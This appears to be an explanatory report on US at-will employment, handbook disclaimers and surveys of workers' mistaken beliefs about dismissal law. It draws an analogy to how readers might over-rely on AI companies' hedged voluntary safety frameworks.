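# How Readers Understand Employment Disclaimers and At-Will Terms, and What This Implies for Reliance on AI Safety Commitments

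## At-will employment, handbook disclaimers and hedged safety policies

Employers in the United States can lawfully dismiss most private-sector workers without a reason, and many state this in their employee handbooks. Since the 1990s researchers have asked workers what protection they think they have. Most respondents believed that the law forbids arbitrary dismissal, often with the employer's contrary statement in front of them. Their answers are relevant to how people understand any document that one party writes alone, that sounds like a promise, and that leaves its writer free to do otherwise. Companies that build advanced AI systems now publish such documents about safety. Whether the public, investors and policymakers can reasonably rely on them depends partly on what readers take them to mean. Employment law has a long record of similar documents and of how readers misunderstand them.

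### The at-will rule

Employment at will means that either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not specifically forbid, or for no reason. *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, by the law professor Pauline Kim (1997), quotes the classic formula from an 1884 Tennessee court decision, that an employer may dismiss "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong." Medieval English courts had treated an open-ended hiring as a hiring for a year, and some American courts still did so in the nineteenth century. Phillips's *Disclaimers of Wrongful Discharge Liability* traces the shift to at-will employment to an 1877 treatise by Horace Wood, whose cited cases may not have supported him, and finds that the rule was general across the country by the early twentieth century. The employer can also cut pay, hours or benefits without notice, according to an undated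 overview by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL).

The exceptions to at-will employment are narrow. An employer may not dismiss a worker because of race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age or disability, or retaliate against a worker for using certain legal rights, such as claiming overtime pay or taking part in union activity. In most states, an employer also may not dismiss a worker for a reason that violates a clear public policy, such as refusing to commit perjury or serving on a jury. A minority of states add a duty of good faith, which their courts interpret differently. Many unfair dismissals are still lawful. Under Missouri law as Kim describes it, a restaurant cook fired for reporting fire-code violations to a government agency can sue, but a worker fired for telling a supervisor about a colleague's theft cannot.

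Under a just-cause rule, an employer may dismiss a worker only for a good reason, such as poor performance, misconduct or lack of work. Most union contracts contain a just-cause clause, and civil-service rules give many public employees similar protection. Just-cause and at-will rules usually lead to the same result, since both allow a company to lay off staff when there isn't enough work or dismiss someone who does the job badly. They differ when the worker has done nothing wrong. An at-will employer may replace a satisfactory worker with a cheaper one, dismiss him because a supervisor dislikes him, or fire him for a theft he can prove he did not commit. A just-cause rule would probably bar those dismissals.

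At-will status is only a default rule, which applies when the parties have not agreed otherwise. Hillman (2015) notes in *Drafting Chapter 2 of the ALI's Employment Law Restatement* that the *Restatement of Employment Law*, the American Law Institute's summary of court-made law, counts it as the default in 49 states and the District of Columbia. The exception is Montana, where a 1987 statute requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. Elsewhere, an employer and a worker can write a just-cause requirement into a contract, but few do. Kim cites a survey of employers in five states by the legal scholar J. Hoult Verkerke, in which 52% contracted expressly for at-will employment, 33% left the matter open and 15% promised to dismiss only for cause. She thinks the 15% is too high, because Verkerke counted every written statement about cause as an enforceable promise, regardless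 of how local courts would have treated it.

Defenders of the rule take this pattern as a sign of what people want. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in 1984 that the words "at will" have their literal meaning, and that workers would not routinely accept such terms if the terms left them worse off. Kim disputes the premise that workers know the terms. A worker who believes that the law already requires just cause has no reason to bargain for it, so her silence is poor evidence of what she wants. Kim's survey found that a large majority of respondents held this belief. One response, which Kim takes from the legal economists Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, is to set the default against the better-informed side. If the law presumed just cause, an employer that wanted at-will terms would have to announce them. But this works only if people learn the terms from reading the announcement, and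 Kim had doubts about that. Many employers were already making such announcements by then, for a different reason.

### Promises and disclaimers in handbooks

Many employers hand out a manual instead of negotiating terms with individual workers. Courts long treated these manuals as statements of policy with no legal force, but many reversed that position in the 1980s. An early and influential case is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985). Richard Woolley, an engineering section head at a drug company, had no written contract, but he received a personnel manual within weeks of starting work. Its pages on termination covered layoff, discharge for poor performance, disciplinary discharge, retirement and resignation, but had no category for dismissal without cause. The company fired him in 1978, after his superiors had lost confidence in him. The court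 held that a manual of this sort can bind the employer to dismiss only for cause. It reasoned that the manual is an offer, which employees accept by continuing to work when they are free to leave, and that this continued work is also what they give in exchange. A worker need not prove that he relied on the manual, because the court presumes that he did.

Most states now enforce handbook promises on some version of this theory. *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements* (Befort, 2017) lists Georgia, Florida and Missouri as exceptions. Missouri's position comes from its Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. McDonnell Douglas Corp.* (1988), in which an aircraft maker had dismissed a clerk for absences. The company's handbook listed 42 rules and said that breaking them was cause for discipline or discharge. The court called the handbook "merely an informational statement of McDonnell's self-imposed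 policies." It reasoned that no reasonable at-will employee could have taken the handbook for an offer, because several rules were general enough to leave the company broad discretion and the company could change any of them at any time. Missouri courts have since gone further. Kim cites a 1991 appeal in which even a written contract with an express just-cause clause did not override the at-will presumption.

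The two courts drew opposite conclusions from an employer's power to rewrite its manual. Hoffmann-La Roche had also kept that power and argued that a document so easy to change could not be binding. The New Jersey judges answered that one could just as easily suppose the company wanted to keep an important document up to date.

The court also told employers how to avoid the ruling. A company that did not want its manual to bind it need only state, in a very prominent place, that the manual promises nothing and that the company keeps the power to fire anyone with or without good cause. Employers took this advice, and Pedersen, in *A Subjective Approach to Contracts*, dates the spread of disclaimers to soon after the decision. Phillips sees the disclaimers as the usual business response to a costly new liability, which is to contract out of it. Kim's survey includes a short promise that the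 "Company will resort to dismissal for just and sufficient cause only" and a short disclaimer that keeps the company's power to dismiss its workers "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause."

In West Virginia, a definite promise in a handbook not to dismiss employees except for specified reasons may form a contract, but a clear and prominent disclaimer protects the employer from being bound by it (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023). Most states reach about the same result. Courts make exceptions when the disclaimer is obscure or hard to find, and the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions require that it be conspicuous and tell employees their jobs can be ended at will. Some courts also find a handbook ambiguous if it contains both a specific promise of job security and a disclaimer, and leave its meaning to a jury. Pedersen compared pairs of similar cases with different outcomes.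 Courts that ruled for the employer tended to ask what the employer had intended by the disclaimer, while those that ruled for the worker asked what the handbook as a whole had led employees to expect.

Nearly every American handbook now carries a disclaimer, so Befort concludes that handbook promises are in practice unenforceable again. An employer that left out the disclaimer can usually add one later. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, the Supreme Court of California allowed an employer to unilaterally end a job-security policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, even though the condition the company had set for ending it had never occurred. Befort counts this as the majority view, provided the employer gives reasonable notice and leaves intact the benefits that workers have already earned. Courts in a smaller group of states require the employee's consent or some new benefit in return.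 The Connecticut judges reasoned that a worker who receives the new handbook can resign or keep working, and under the majority rule she loses her protection either way.

### Mistakes about the text and mistakes about the law

A person who misunderstands a disclaimer may be mistaken about the text, meaning what the document says, or about the law. A mistake about the law is a wrong belief about the document's legal effect, or about what the law requires regardless of what the document says.

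Suppose a worker reads in her handbook that the company may dismiss her "with or without cause." She understands that the company is claiming a right to fire her for no reason, but she thinks a court would forbid it. Her mistake is understandable, since courts do refuse to enforce some terms, such as an agreement to work for less than the minimum wage. For an ordinary at-will job, however, a court would allow the dismissal. Larger type and plainer words would help a colleague who had skimmed the page and missed the point. They would do little for her, because she already understands the sentence and it doesn't tell her how a court would rule.

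Research does not always separate misreading a disclaimer from misunderstanding the law. Kim asked respondents whether a court would find a dismissal lawful but did not ask what the disclaimer meant, so either mistake could produce a wrong answer. The law also varies by state. A worker who believes that a handbook promise of "just and sufficient cause only" binds her employer may well be right in New Jersey but is mistaken about the law in Missouri, even if she reads the words the same way in both states.

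### From handbooks to AI safety frameworks

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its models. It resembles an employee handbook in that one party writes it, publishes it to win trust, and reserves the right to depart from it. Employers issue handbooks partly out of self-interest. Befort lists better morale, a favorable image in the community and a workforce less inclined to unionize among the benefits to employers, and the trial judge in Woolley's case thought that Hoffmann-La Roche had offered good benefits to steer its staff away from a union contract. A company that publishes a voluntary safety policy may similarly hope to make binding regulation look unnecessary, though this claim about motive would need its own evidence.

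Handbooks and AI safety frameworks can also hedge commitments in similar ways, with a soft verb, a condition, a grant of discretion or a right to change the commitment. Hoffmann-La Roche's manual stated a policy of keeping employees who did their work well "to the extent consistent with company requirements." Despite that hedge, the New Jersey court thought a jury could find the termination provisions binding. Under Missouri's reasoning, a safety framework would be much less likely to be binding, at least where the company had described its policy as voluntary, left the key terms to its own judgment and kept the power to amend them. Readers of a framework can make the same two mistakes as readers of a handbook. They may read "we intend to" as "we will," or they may notice the hedge but assume that some regulator would enforce the commitment anyway.

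The legal doctrine carries over less easily. The New Jersey court could treat a worker's labor as given in exchange for the employer's promise. Most members of the public give an AI company nothing in exchange for its safety framework, so a court would have trouble finding a contract with them. They may still act on the framework, as when an investor buys shares or a legislator decides that a bill can wait. The closer legal analogy is therefore reliance, which already has a place in employment law. Hillman quotes the *Restatement*'s rule that a promise to limit dismissal binds an employer if it "reasonably induces detrimental reliance by the employee," as when someone gives up another job because of it.

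The answer then depends on whether reliance was reasonable, meaning that the law regards acting on the statement as justified for a person in that position. The New Jersey judges thought it almost inevitable that an employee would regard the company manual as a binding commitment, while the Missouri judges thought that no reasonable employee could take the manual in their case for an offer. Both made claims about readers, but neither opinion cites any study of what readers believed. Even if studies showed that most people make the same mistake about a hedged promise, it would still be an open question whether a mistake being common makes it reasonable to rely on the promise.

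## Surveys of what workers believe the law protects

Law professors who debated at-will employment in the 1980s and 1990s made claims about what workers believe without asking them, as did the judges in the handbook cases. Epstein's *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984) defended the rule as both fair and useful, and judged a contract by its benefits when the parties make it. That test assumes that the parties know what they are agreeing to, and Epstein thought the words "at will" were clear enough for workers to understand. Andrew Morriss, who also defended the rule, argued in 1996 that an at-will employer plainly has no legal responsibilities. "How then are employees systematically fooled?" he asked. Kim points out that Morriss overlooked the exceptions to the rule, such as discrimination law.

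The defenders also expected experience to correct any mistakes. Epstein thought a worker who had made a bad bargain would probably not repeat it. J. Hoult Verkerke, whose survey of employers found that few promised just cause, added that many workers would have lost a job or have friends who had, and would learn the rule that way. He also looked for indirect evidence in his survey. Knowledge of the law presumably varies by occupation, so if ignorance stops workers from bargaining for just-cause terms, those terms should be more common in some occupations than in others. Verkerke found no such variation, so he saw no support for the theory that workers are ignorant. Kim thought the contracts might be uniform for a different reason. An employer that sets up hearings and appeals for one employee will probably extend them to all, so no individual has much reason to accept lower wages to get them,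 however well she knows the law.

A few researchers had already surveyed people directly, but mostly about what the law should be. Forbes and Jones telephoned people in Omaha in 1983 and asked whether firing someone without a good reason was ethical, and whether they would support a law against it. Callahan mailed a questionnaire to people around Syracuse, New York, in 1989 and asked whether workers who lost their jobs for opposing illegal or unethical conduct should win in court. Both surveys found considerable support for limits on dismissal. Forbes and Jones also reported that few respondents knew an employer could fire without cause. Their article leaves the exact question unclear, though, and judging by their paraphrase, it may have been about firing someone without *giving* a reason, which is a matter of procedure.

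Schmedemann and Parks (1994) tested legal knowledge and concluded that people's perceptions were "fundamentally accurate." The respondents were 220 business students and 46 lawyers, who filled in the survey during coursework on related topics. They had to assume that the employee had lost the job for poor performance, then answer questions about rights such as an explanation or a review by a senior manager. A just-cause rule also permits dismissal for poor performance, so the survey could not test whether respondents knew that an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone.

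### The St. Louis survey

Between August and October 1996, Kim surveyed people at the six unemployment claims offices in St. Louis City and County. Missouri then required new claimants to appear in person, and many had to wait for a counselor, so they had time to fill in a form. Of 398 people approached, 337 agreed, a response rate of nearly 85%. About half of the respondents were Black and 46% were white, and 45% had earned less than $15,000 a year in their last job. Kim chose people looking for work because most employees are not comparing job offers at any given time. If knowledge of the law affects the terms that employers offer, the knowledge of people who are comparing offers matters most.

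The form described eight dismissals and asked whether each was lawful or unlawful. Its instructions ruled out union representation, any agreement on terms, and discrimination by race, sex, national origin, religion, age or disability. It asked respondents what they believed a court would find, "NOT what you would like the result to be." It never used the phrase "at will," so they needed to know what the rule allows but not its name. These eight questions mentioned no handbook, so a wrong answer reflects a mistake about the law rather than a misreading of a document.

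The table gives Kim's error rates.

| Reason for the dismissal | Missouri law | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor dislikes the worker personally | Lawful | 89.0% |
| Company mistakenly believes the worker stole money | Lawful | 87.2% |
| Company plans to hire someone at a lower wage | Lawful | 82.2% |
| Worker told a supervisor about a colleague's theft | Lawful | 79.2% |
| Not enough work | Lawful | 18.7% |
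| Unsatisfactory performance | Lawful | 7.7% |
| Worker refused to take part in illegal billing | Unlawful | 10.4% |
| Worker reported fire-code violations to the government | Unlawful | 8.9% |

Almost all the errors came from respondents thinking that lawful dismissals were unlawful. On average, they were wrong 9.6% of the time on the two unlawful dismissals and 60.7% of the time on the six lawful ones. Two of the six, for poor performance and for lack of work, lower the average because they would also be lawful under a just-cause rule, and most people got them right. On the other four, where the employer had no good reason, the average error rate was 84.4%.

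In Kim's survey, at least 78% of respondents answered correctly on each of four questions, and at most 21% did on each of the other four. The overall score was 51%, about what guessing would produce, but guessing would have put the share of right answers near half on every question. A belief that the law requires just cause for dismissal would produce the pattern in the survey. A worker who held that belief would call the dismissals for poor performance and lack of work lawful and the other six unlawful, and would get four of the eight right.

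Individual scores fit the same explanation. Kim set aside the two dismissals that either rule would allow and counted right answers on the other six. Someone who consistently applied a just-cause rule would get two right, the dismissals involving illegal billing and the fire code. In the survey, 206 respondents (63%) got exactly two right. Random guessing would have given about 23% of people a score of two and about 34% a score of four or more. Fewer than 10% of Kim's respondents scored four or more.

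The wording may have raised two of the highest error rates. In the question about personal dislike, the supervisor fires a worker accused of dishonesty despite knowing that he is innocent, and some respondents may have objected to the false accusation more than to the dislike. In the question about stolen money, the worker can prove the company's mistake "in court," which may have suggested that the proof would matter legally. The question about a cheaper replacement has neither problem, since it describes a satisfactory worker whose employer wants to pay less. Its 82.2% is probably the best single estimate of how many respondents thought that the law required a good reason for firing. The form also did not say that the employer was private, and civil-service rules protect many government workers. However, few respondents had worked for the government, and excluding them and those who named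 no industry lowers the figure only slightly, to 81.5%.

Respondents with more education and higher earnings scored somewhat better. On the six questions that distinguish the two rules, respondents without a high school diploma were right 35% of the time, those with only a diploma 37.5%, college graduates 44% and those with some graduate education 50%. Scores rose from 37% among people who had earned less than $15,000 to 44% among those who had earned $50,000 or more. The differences were statistically significant, but the top education group had only 18 people and the top earnings group 14, and the two groups probably overlapped. Someone who consistently believed that the law required just cause would get two of the six questions right, and the most educated group averaged three.

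Epstein's defense does not require every worker to know the law. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that if enough shoppers compare offers, sellers have to give everyone competitive terms, because they cannot tell which shoppers are informed. For electric clothes dryers, they thought one shopper in three might be enough. Kim counted respondents as informed if they got more than half of the six questions right. Fewer than 10% met this generous standard. The comparison between the two figures is loose because the one-third figure depends on assumed prices and markups. But comparing employers is harder than comparing dryers. A job seeker may receive few offers and may lose one by waiting for the next. To compare offers on job security, she needs to know each company's dismissal practices as well as the law.

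### The sample, the two answers and wishful thinking

People filing for unemployment benefits are not typical workers, and it is hard to say how that would bias the results. Losing a job may have taught some of them the law, as Epstein and Verkerke expected, in which case other workers would know even less. But workers who know how little protection they have may look for a union job or an employer with a reputation for fairness, and so be less likely to file for benefits. Any such effect would be limited to people who had been fired, and Kim estimates that 35% to 70% of claimants had been laid off or had quit. College graduates were also underrepresented, making up 14.8% of respondents aged 25 and over, compared with 25.3% of that age group in the area. Since graduates did only a little better than everyone else, a more representative sample would probably have given similar results.

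A more serious limitation is that respondents could choose between only two answers. Those with no idea had to guess or leave the question blank, and no more than 3% left any question blank. The 89.0% who called a dismissal for personal dislike unlawful may therefore include people who were guessing, and Kim did not ask how confident they were. Guesses would not necessarily divide evenly, because someone who doesn't know the rule but finds a dismissal unfair will probably guess that it is unlawful. Such guesses would produce the same one-sided errors as a firm belief.

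Respondents may also have reported the law they wished for. All of them were seeking benefits, most had recently lost a job, and some may have thought that their answers could affect their claims. Kim tried to prevent this by asking them to predict what a court would find and by stating in bold type that nobody at the agency would see the form. The answers also don't look like simple self-interest, because many respondents had been laid off, yet only 18.7% said that a dismissal for lack of work was unlawful. They distinguished dismissals they could think fair from those they could not. A wish for fairness is harder to rule out, because workers who ignored the instructions and only wished that the law forbade unfair dismissals would tick the same boxes as workers who believed that it did.

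A national survey from the same decade makes it less likely that the benefits office itself produced the result. In *What Workers Want* (1999), Richard Freeman and Joel Rogers reported on a survey of workers across the country. According to Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?*, 83% of their respondents thought it unlawful to fire an employee "for no reason." That wording puts the at-will rule more directly than any of Kim's scenarios, and the result is very close to her 82.2% for a cheaper replacement. It cannot show whether the belief has lasted, because the updated edition of the book has no new polling, as Hutchison (2007) notes in *What Workers Want or What Labor Experts Want Them to Want?*

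### A fairness norm taken for law

Kim next gave the survey to workers in New York and California, where the law differs from Missouri's. California courts enforce even general promises of job security, New York courts demand specific language and proof that the worker relied on it, and the states also recognize different exceptions to the at-will rule. If workers learned their rights from the law around them, their answers should have differed too. Kim (1999), in *Norms, learning, and law*, found remarkably similar patterns in all three states, and the small differences did not follow the differences in law. Estlund gives the percentages of respondents who thought two of the dismissals unlawful:

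| Reason for the dismissal | Missouri | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dislike | 91.7% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Cheaper replacement | 82.2% | 81.3% | 86.1% |

Missouri's 91.7% comes from the same answers as the earlier 89.0%, without the 3% of respondents who left the question blank.

Experience made little difference either. Kim used regression analysis to test whether workers knew the law better if they had belonged to a union workplace, had hired and fired other people, had themselves been fired, or had worked for many years. None of these had a significant effect on accuracy. This is strong evidence against the idea that workers learn the rule through experience in the labor market. The result is most surprising for people who had dismissed others, since they might be expected to know what the law allowed them to do.

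Kim argues that workers mistake a norm of fairness for a legal rule. Most employers usually dismiss people only for a reason, and most people think it would be unfair to do otherwise. Workers see this practice and share this moral view, so they assume the law requires a reason. They then tend to notice what confirms their belief and overlook what doesn't. Even an unfair dismissal may not change a worker's mind, since she can conclude that her employer broke the law and got away with it.

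Kim takes an economic explanation of the norm from Edward Rock and Michael Wachter. Employers and workers both invest in a job, through training and skills that are worth less elsewhere. An employer that fires people arbitrarily discourages the rest from making that investment, damages morale and may have to pay higher wages. It therefore has reason to fire only for cause, even though no court would require it. Rock and Wachter defended at-will employment on this basis, reading the absence of just-cause clauses as a decision by both sides to keep the courts out of a relationship that works well enough without them. Kim's results weaken that reading, because workers who think the courts already enforce the norm have not decided to keep them out.

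Estlund suggests that employers strengthen workers' belief that the law protects them by overestimating the legal risk of dismissing someone. She cites a RAND Corporation study that put the direct cost of wrongful-discharge law at about $100 per dismissal, and found that employers chose the size of their workforce as if the cost were a hundred times higher. She warns that the higher figure may be much too high, but thinks that employers would still be overestimating if it were wrong by a factor of ten. Human-resources professionals, whose standing depends partly on the threat of lawsuits, encouraged companies to set up internal hearings where employees could challenge a dismissal. Companies that hold these hearings usually don't promise to dismiss only for cause. A worker who sees her employer hold hearings and document its reasons could easily conclude that the law requires it to.

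Some critics of the at-will rule had suggested instead that workers know an employer cannot legally fire them because of race or sex, and may generalize from this to all arbitrary dismissals. The comparison between states cannot rule this out, since federal discrimination law is the same in all three. The two explanations are also compatible, because a worker who thinks unfair dismissals are illegal will see the discrimination cases she hears about as support for her view.

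Estreicher (2002), in *Human Behavior and the Economic Paradigm at Work*, questions whether workers are misjudging anything that matters to them. Outside of layoffs, where a just-cause rule would hardly help, most employees are fairly secure in practice. Unjustified dismissals affect a small share of the workforce in any year, so workers may sensibly place little value on protection against them. Similarly, Estreicher suggests that employers may be wise to treat every dismissal as if a court will examine it, as he advises his own clients, because so many workers could bring some kind of claim. His argument could explain why workers seldom look up the rule or bargain over it. It does not explain their answers to Kim, who asked what a court would decide, not how likely they were to need one.

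### Surveys since 2015

*American Workers' Experiences with Power, Information, and Rights on the Job* (Hertel-Fernandez 2020) reports the closest recent survey. In November 2019, the polling firm YouGov asked a national sample of 1,212 employees whether each of seven actions by a private business was legal under federal law. Unlike Kim's respondents, they could answer that they were not sure.

Respondents classified 47% of the actions correctly on average, and again did much better on the illegal ones. Most knew that a business may not fire a worker for being Black (86%), promote people for their religious views (72%) or discipline someone for organizing a union (70%). Fewer knew that it may generally fire a worker for something said on social media (48%), may pay a worker more for losing weight (29%) or may promote a worker for supporting a political candidate (13%). The survey also treated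 firing a worker for being gay as legal, and 13% gave that answer. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this at the time, and the Supreme Court held it illegal in June 2020, so that item is poor evidence that respondents misunderstood the law.

A low score in this survey can reflect uncertainty as well as mistaken belief. A similar poll by Data for Progress in the same month helps to separate the two. In that poll, 69% of adults thought it illegal to promote a worker for supporting a candidate, so most people were mistaken on that question. Only 36% thought it illegal to pay a worker more for losing weight, and 29% in the YouGov survey knew that this was legal, which suggests that many people had no firm view. The comparison is rough because the two polls had different respondents, but it supports the suspicion that some of Kim's respondents were also guessing.

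The social media question is the closest of the seven to an ordinary at-will dismissal, and respondents did far better on it than Kim's respondents did on the question about firing someone to hire a cheaper replacement. Workers probably had not learned the rule in the meantime. Many people would consider an offensive post misconduct and a good reason to fire someone, so even those who believe the law requires just cause could get the question right.

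Hertel-Fernandez's results agree with Kim's on other points. The share of respondents who thought it illegal to fire a gay worker was the same in states that had banned it and states that had not, further evidence that people do not learn their rights from local law. Average scores rose with family income, from 38% below $30,000 to 55% at $150,000 or more, and union members scored 49% against 47% for everyone else. But none of the questions was about being fired for no reason or to save money. The survey therefore confirms the direction of the error but does not measure how many workers still believe that the law requires just cause.

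Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez (2021), in *Ending At-Will Employment*, state that workers overestimate their protection "until they experience the effects of at-will employment firsthand." Kim's regressions contradict the idea that experience corrects the mistake, since workers who had been fired knew the law no better than others. Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez also report that 47% of workers in the Data for Progress poll that asked about political candidates and weight loss said an employer had at some time fired them for a bad reason or for none. If such an experience taught people the rule, about half of the workforce should know it, and error rates above 80% would be hard to explain. The 47% reflects workers' own view of what happened and covers whole careers, so it is consistent with Estreicher's point that the risk in any one year is small.

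For the claim that workers overestimate their rights, Andrias and Hertel-Fernandez cite only Kim, Freeman and Rogers, and the 2019 YouGov survey. They were arguing for a just-cause law, so they had good reason to cite any newer evidence they knew of. *Fired with No Reason, No Warning, No Severance* (2022), from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for such laws, reports on a YouGov survey of 1,849 people in the workforce about their experience of discipline and dismissal. No survey from 2015 to 2026 is known to repeat Kim's scenarios, so the best figures on what workers believe about dismissal without a good reason are still those from the 1990s.

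## Survey questions that show workers a disclaimer or a promise

Later in the St. Louis form, Kim tested whether a plainly worded disclaimer would correct workers' mistakes about the law. The test added a written statement from the employer to a dismissal that respondents had already judged.

### One dismissal and four statements

In each of these questions, a company fires a satisfactory worker in order to hire someone who will do the same job for less. This dismissal had also been the opening question on the form, where 82.2% of respondents wrongly called it unlawful. Now they judged it four more times, each time after reading a different statement:

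- a disclaimer in the personnel manual, reserving the company's right to fire "at any time, for any reason, with or without cause"
- a letter offering "permanent employment"
- a line in the manual telling new workers that they become permanent employees after a 90-day probation
- a promise in the manual that the company "will resort to dismissal for just and sufficient cause only"

Respondents again had to predict what a court would find. Kim reads Missouri law as allowing all four dismissals, because only a clear agreement for a fixed term seems to override the at-will rule there. The table gives her percentages and the number of people each one represents.

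| Employer's statement | Lawful | Unlawful | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (opening question) | 60 (17.8%) | 277 (82.2%) | 0 |
| Disclaimer | 122 (36.2%) | 211 (62.6%) | 4 |
| Letter offering "permanent employment" | 47 (13.9%) | 286 (84.9%) | 4 |
| "Permanent" after probation | 54 (16.0%) | 278 (82.5%) | 5 |
| Just-cause promise | 55 (16.3%) | 276 (81.9%) | 6 |

Kim wanted to know whether a written promise of job security makes workers think they have legal protection. These totals are misleading on that question because four out of five workers thought they were protected before they read a promise. The share of "unlawful" answers was 82% to 85% with the three promises and 82% with no statement, but someone who already called the dismissal unlawful could not show that a promise had convinced her. Kim therefore split the sample by the answer to the opening question and looked at how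 many people in each group changed their minds.

| Employer's statement | Changed from unlawful to lawful (of 277) | Changed from lawful to unlawful (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 68 (24.6%) | 6 (10.0%) |
| Letter offering "permanent employment" | 14 (5.1%) | 27 (45.0%) |
| "Permanent" after probation | 21 (7.6%) | 27 (45.0%) |
| Just-cause promise | 30 (10.8%) | 35 (58%) |

Of the 277 people who had thought the dismissal unlawful, 205 (74.0%) still thought so after reading the disclaimer, and four gave no answer. Kim concludes that the disclaimer had no effect on what these people believed. In her figures, however, the number of correct answers doubled, from 60 to 122. The disclaimer informed some people, but most of the sample was still wrong after reading it.

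The promises affected the 60 people who had answered the opening question correctly. Of these, 45% thought that the word "permanent" would protect the worker, and 58% thought that a just-cause promise would. The sampling error on these percentages is about 13 points either way, so the eight-person difference is too small to show that workers trust an explicit promise more than the word "permanent."

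Kim's later surveys in California and New York repeated the disclaimer question. According to Estlund, 67.9% of respondents in California and 69.6% in New York still called the dismissal unlawful after reading the disclaimer, compared with 81.3% and 86.1% without it. The comparable Missouri figure is 63.4%, which is the earlier 62.6% recalculated without blank answers. The disclaimer lowered the error rate by 13 to 19 percentage points across the three states, but most of those who had been mistaken stayed mistaken, so the result is not specific to one city or one set of unemployment offices.

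### Unstable answers and question order

Some respondents changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the employer's statement. Thirty people called the dismissal unlawful when the company had said nothing, then lawful when it had promised to fire only for just and sufficient cause. It is hard to see how that promise could justify the change. They may have been guessing, or tired of filling out the form. Kim noticed something similar in the earlier questions, where 7.7% of respondents thought a company could not lawfully fire someone for bad work. She took this as a sign of some randomness in the answers.

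The disclaimer had a real effect. After reading it, 68 people changed their answer from "unlawful" to "lawful" and 6 changed the other way. The two numbers should have been about equal if people had only been answering inconsistently. The disclaimer may have persuaded somewhat fewer than 68 people, because between 14 and 30 made the same change after reading a promise. If a similar number would have done so after reading anything, the disclaimer persuaded perhaps 38 to 54 people, or 14% to 19% of those who had been mistaken.

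The same check gives weaker evidence that the just-cause promise had an effect, because 30 people changed their answers one way and 35 the other, which unstable answers alone could produce. Still, the 58% is unlikely to mean only that many of the 60 had ticked "lawful" by accident and later returned to what they really thought. If most of them had been ticking boxes at random, about half should also have switched to "unlawful" when asked about the disclaimer, and only six did.

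A rough calculation puts a limit on the problem. Suppose all six respondents who switched had believed from the start that the dismissal was unlawful but ticked the wrong box. Respondents who believed this kept that answer 74% of the time after reading the disclaimer, so there were probably about eight such mistakes among the 60. Of the other 52 respondents, about 28 (54%) changed their answer because of the just-cause promise, and about 20 (38%) because of the word "permanent." Both percentages are a little lower than before, but a substantial effect remains.

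The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The printed form puts the disclaimer before all three promises, so the promises could not have influenced answers about the disclaimer. But respondents who had just read that the company could fire workers "for any reason" would have found the promises more striking, and might have guessed that they were expected to answer differently. This could have inflated the 45% and the 58%.

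Kim describes the dismissal as constant across the questions, but the worker's situation changed slightly. In the opening question his work "has been satisfactory." In the later ones he has done the job well for several years, and in the two about probation and just cause, he also left another job because of what the manual said. These details make the dismissal seem more unfair and would make people more likely to answer "unlawful," so the survey may understate the effect of the disclaimer and overstate the effect of the promises. No question described a worker with several years of service and no statement from the employer, so the size of this bias is unknown.

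### Why the disclaimer failed to persuade most people

The survey did not ask what the manual said, so respondents who kept answering "unlawful" could have been mistaken about either the text or the law. They were less likely to skip the disclaimer than readers of a real handbook, because it was in italics at the start of a question only a few lines long. Still, the other questions cannot show who read it. Someone who ignored every quotation and repeated her original answer would have ticked "unlawful" all four times, but so would someone who read each statement carefully and thought that the law protected the worker regardless. A further question about whether the manual *allows* the company to fire this worker would have distinguished them.

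Many respondents were probably mistaken about the law, since they had called the dismissal unlawful before they saw any disclaimer. Estlund adds that workers may have good reason to discount a disclaimer. An employer that claims a right to fire people "for any reason" overstates its rights, since it may not fire them because of their race, and most people know this. She compares the disclaimer to signs in shops and restaurants claiming "the right to refuse service to anyone," which also misstate the law and which few people take seriously. Earlier in the form, most respondents in St. Louis had correctly identified two dismissals that the law forbids, so they had reason to think that "any reason" could not be literally true. They mistakenly assumed that the law also forbids firing a worker to hire someone cheaper.

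This explanation is plausible, but neither of Kim's studies tests it, because Kim used only one disclaimer. A test would compare that disclaimer with a more limited one, in which the company may fire workers for any reason except those the law forbids. If more people believed the limited version, Estlund would be right that overclaiming is part of the problem.

Her statement that the disclaimer had no effect on three-quarters of the mistaken respondents is also stronger than a question with only two possible answers can support. A worker who was certain that the dismissal was unlawful, and became doubtful after reading the disclaimer, would give the same answer both times, so the survey could miss a good deal of doubt. Many of the 68 who changed their answers may also have had no firm opinion to begin with.

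Workers who call a dismissal unlawful may still not feel safe from it. Estlund suggests that many workers may believe they have a right to keep their jobs but think it is worth little, because an employer can invent a reason to fire them or because going to court is too hard. She points to other evidence that workers fear being fired if they speak up or join a union. Such workers might put little trust in a promise of job security even if they thought it was legally binding, because they would expect the employer to break it and the courts to do nothing. The survey therefore does not show how many of the 205 would act on their belief, for example by turning down another job.

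### When trusting a promise is a mistake

Workers who think they have protection despite a disclaimer are wrong in nearly every state, but workers who trust a promise are wrong only in some. Kim correctly counts this trust as an error in Missouri, whose courts also gave no help to an employee who had relied on a promise of at-will employment. But the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield* (1980) that an employer's statements of policy can create legitimate expectations that a court will enforce. A Minnesota court allowed a claim based on reliance in 1981. An Illinois appellate court read a hospital's policy on economic separations as "a clear offer" to give up the right to dismiss at will, according to *Here's a Disclaimer about Employee Manuals* (1999). Workers in these three states who trusted a written just-cause promise might well have been right.

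The law in some other states is closer to Missouri's. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) listed Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Rhode Island as recognizing none of the three major exceptions to at-will employment, one of which covers promises implied by an employer's words or conduct. Virginia courts require a signed document before they enforce a promise to dismiss only for cause. Because state law varies, it is risky to treat the 58% as a measure of ignorance. In a state that enforces handbook promises, the same answer would be correct, and the mistaken respondents would be the 25 who called the dismissal lawful despite the promise.

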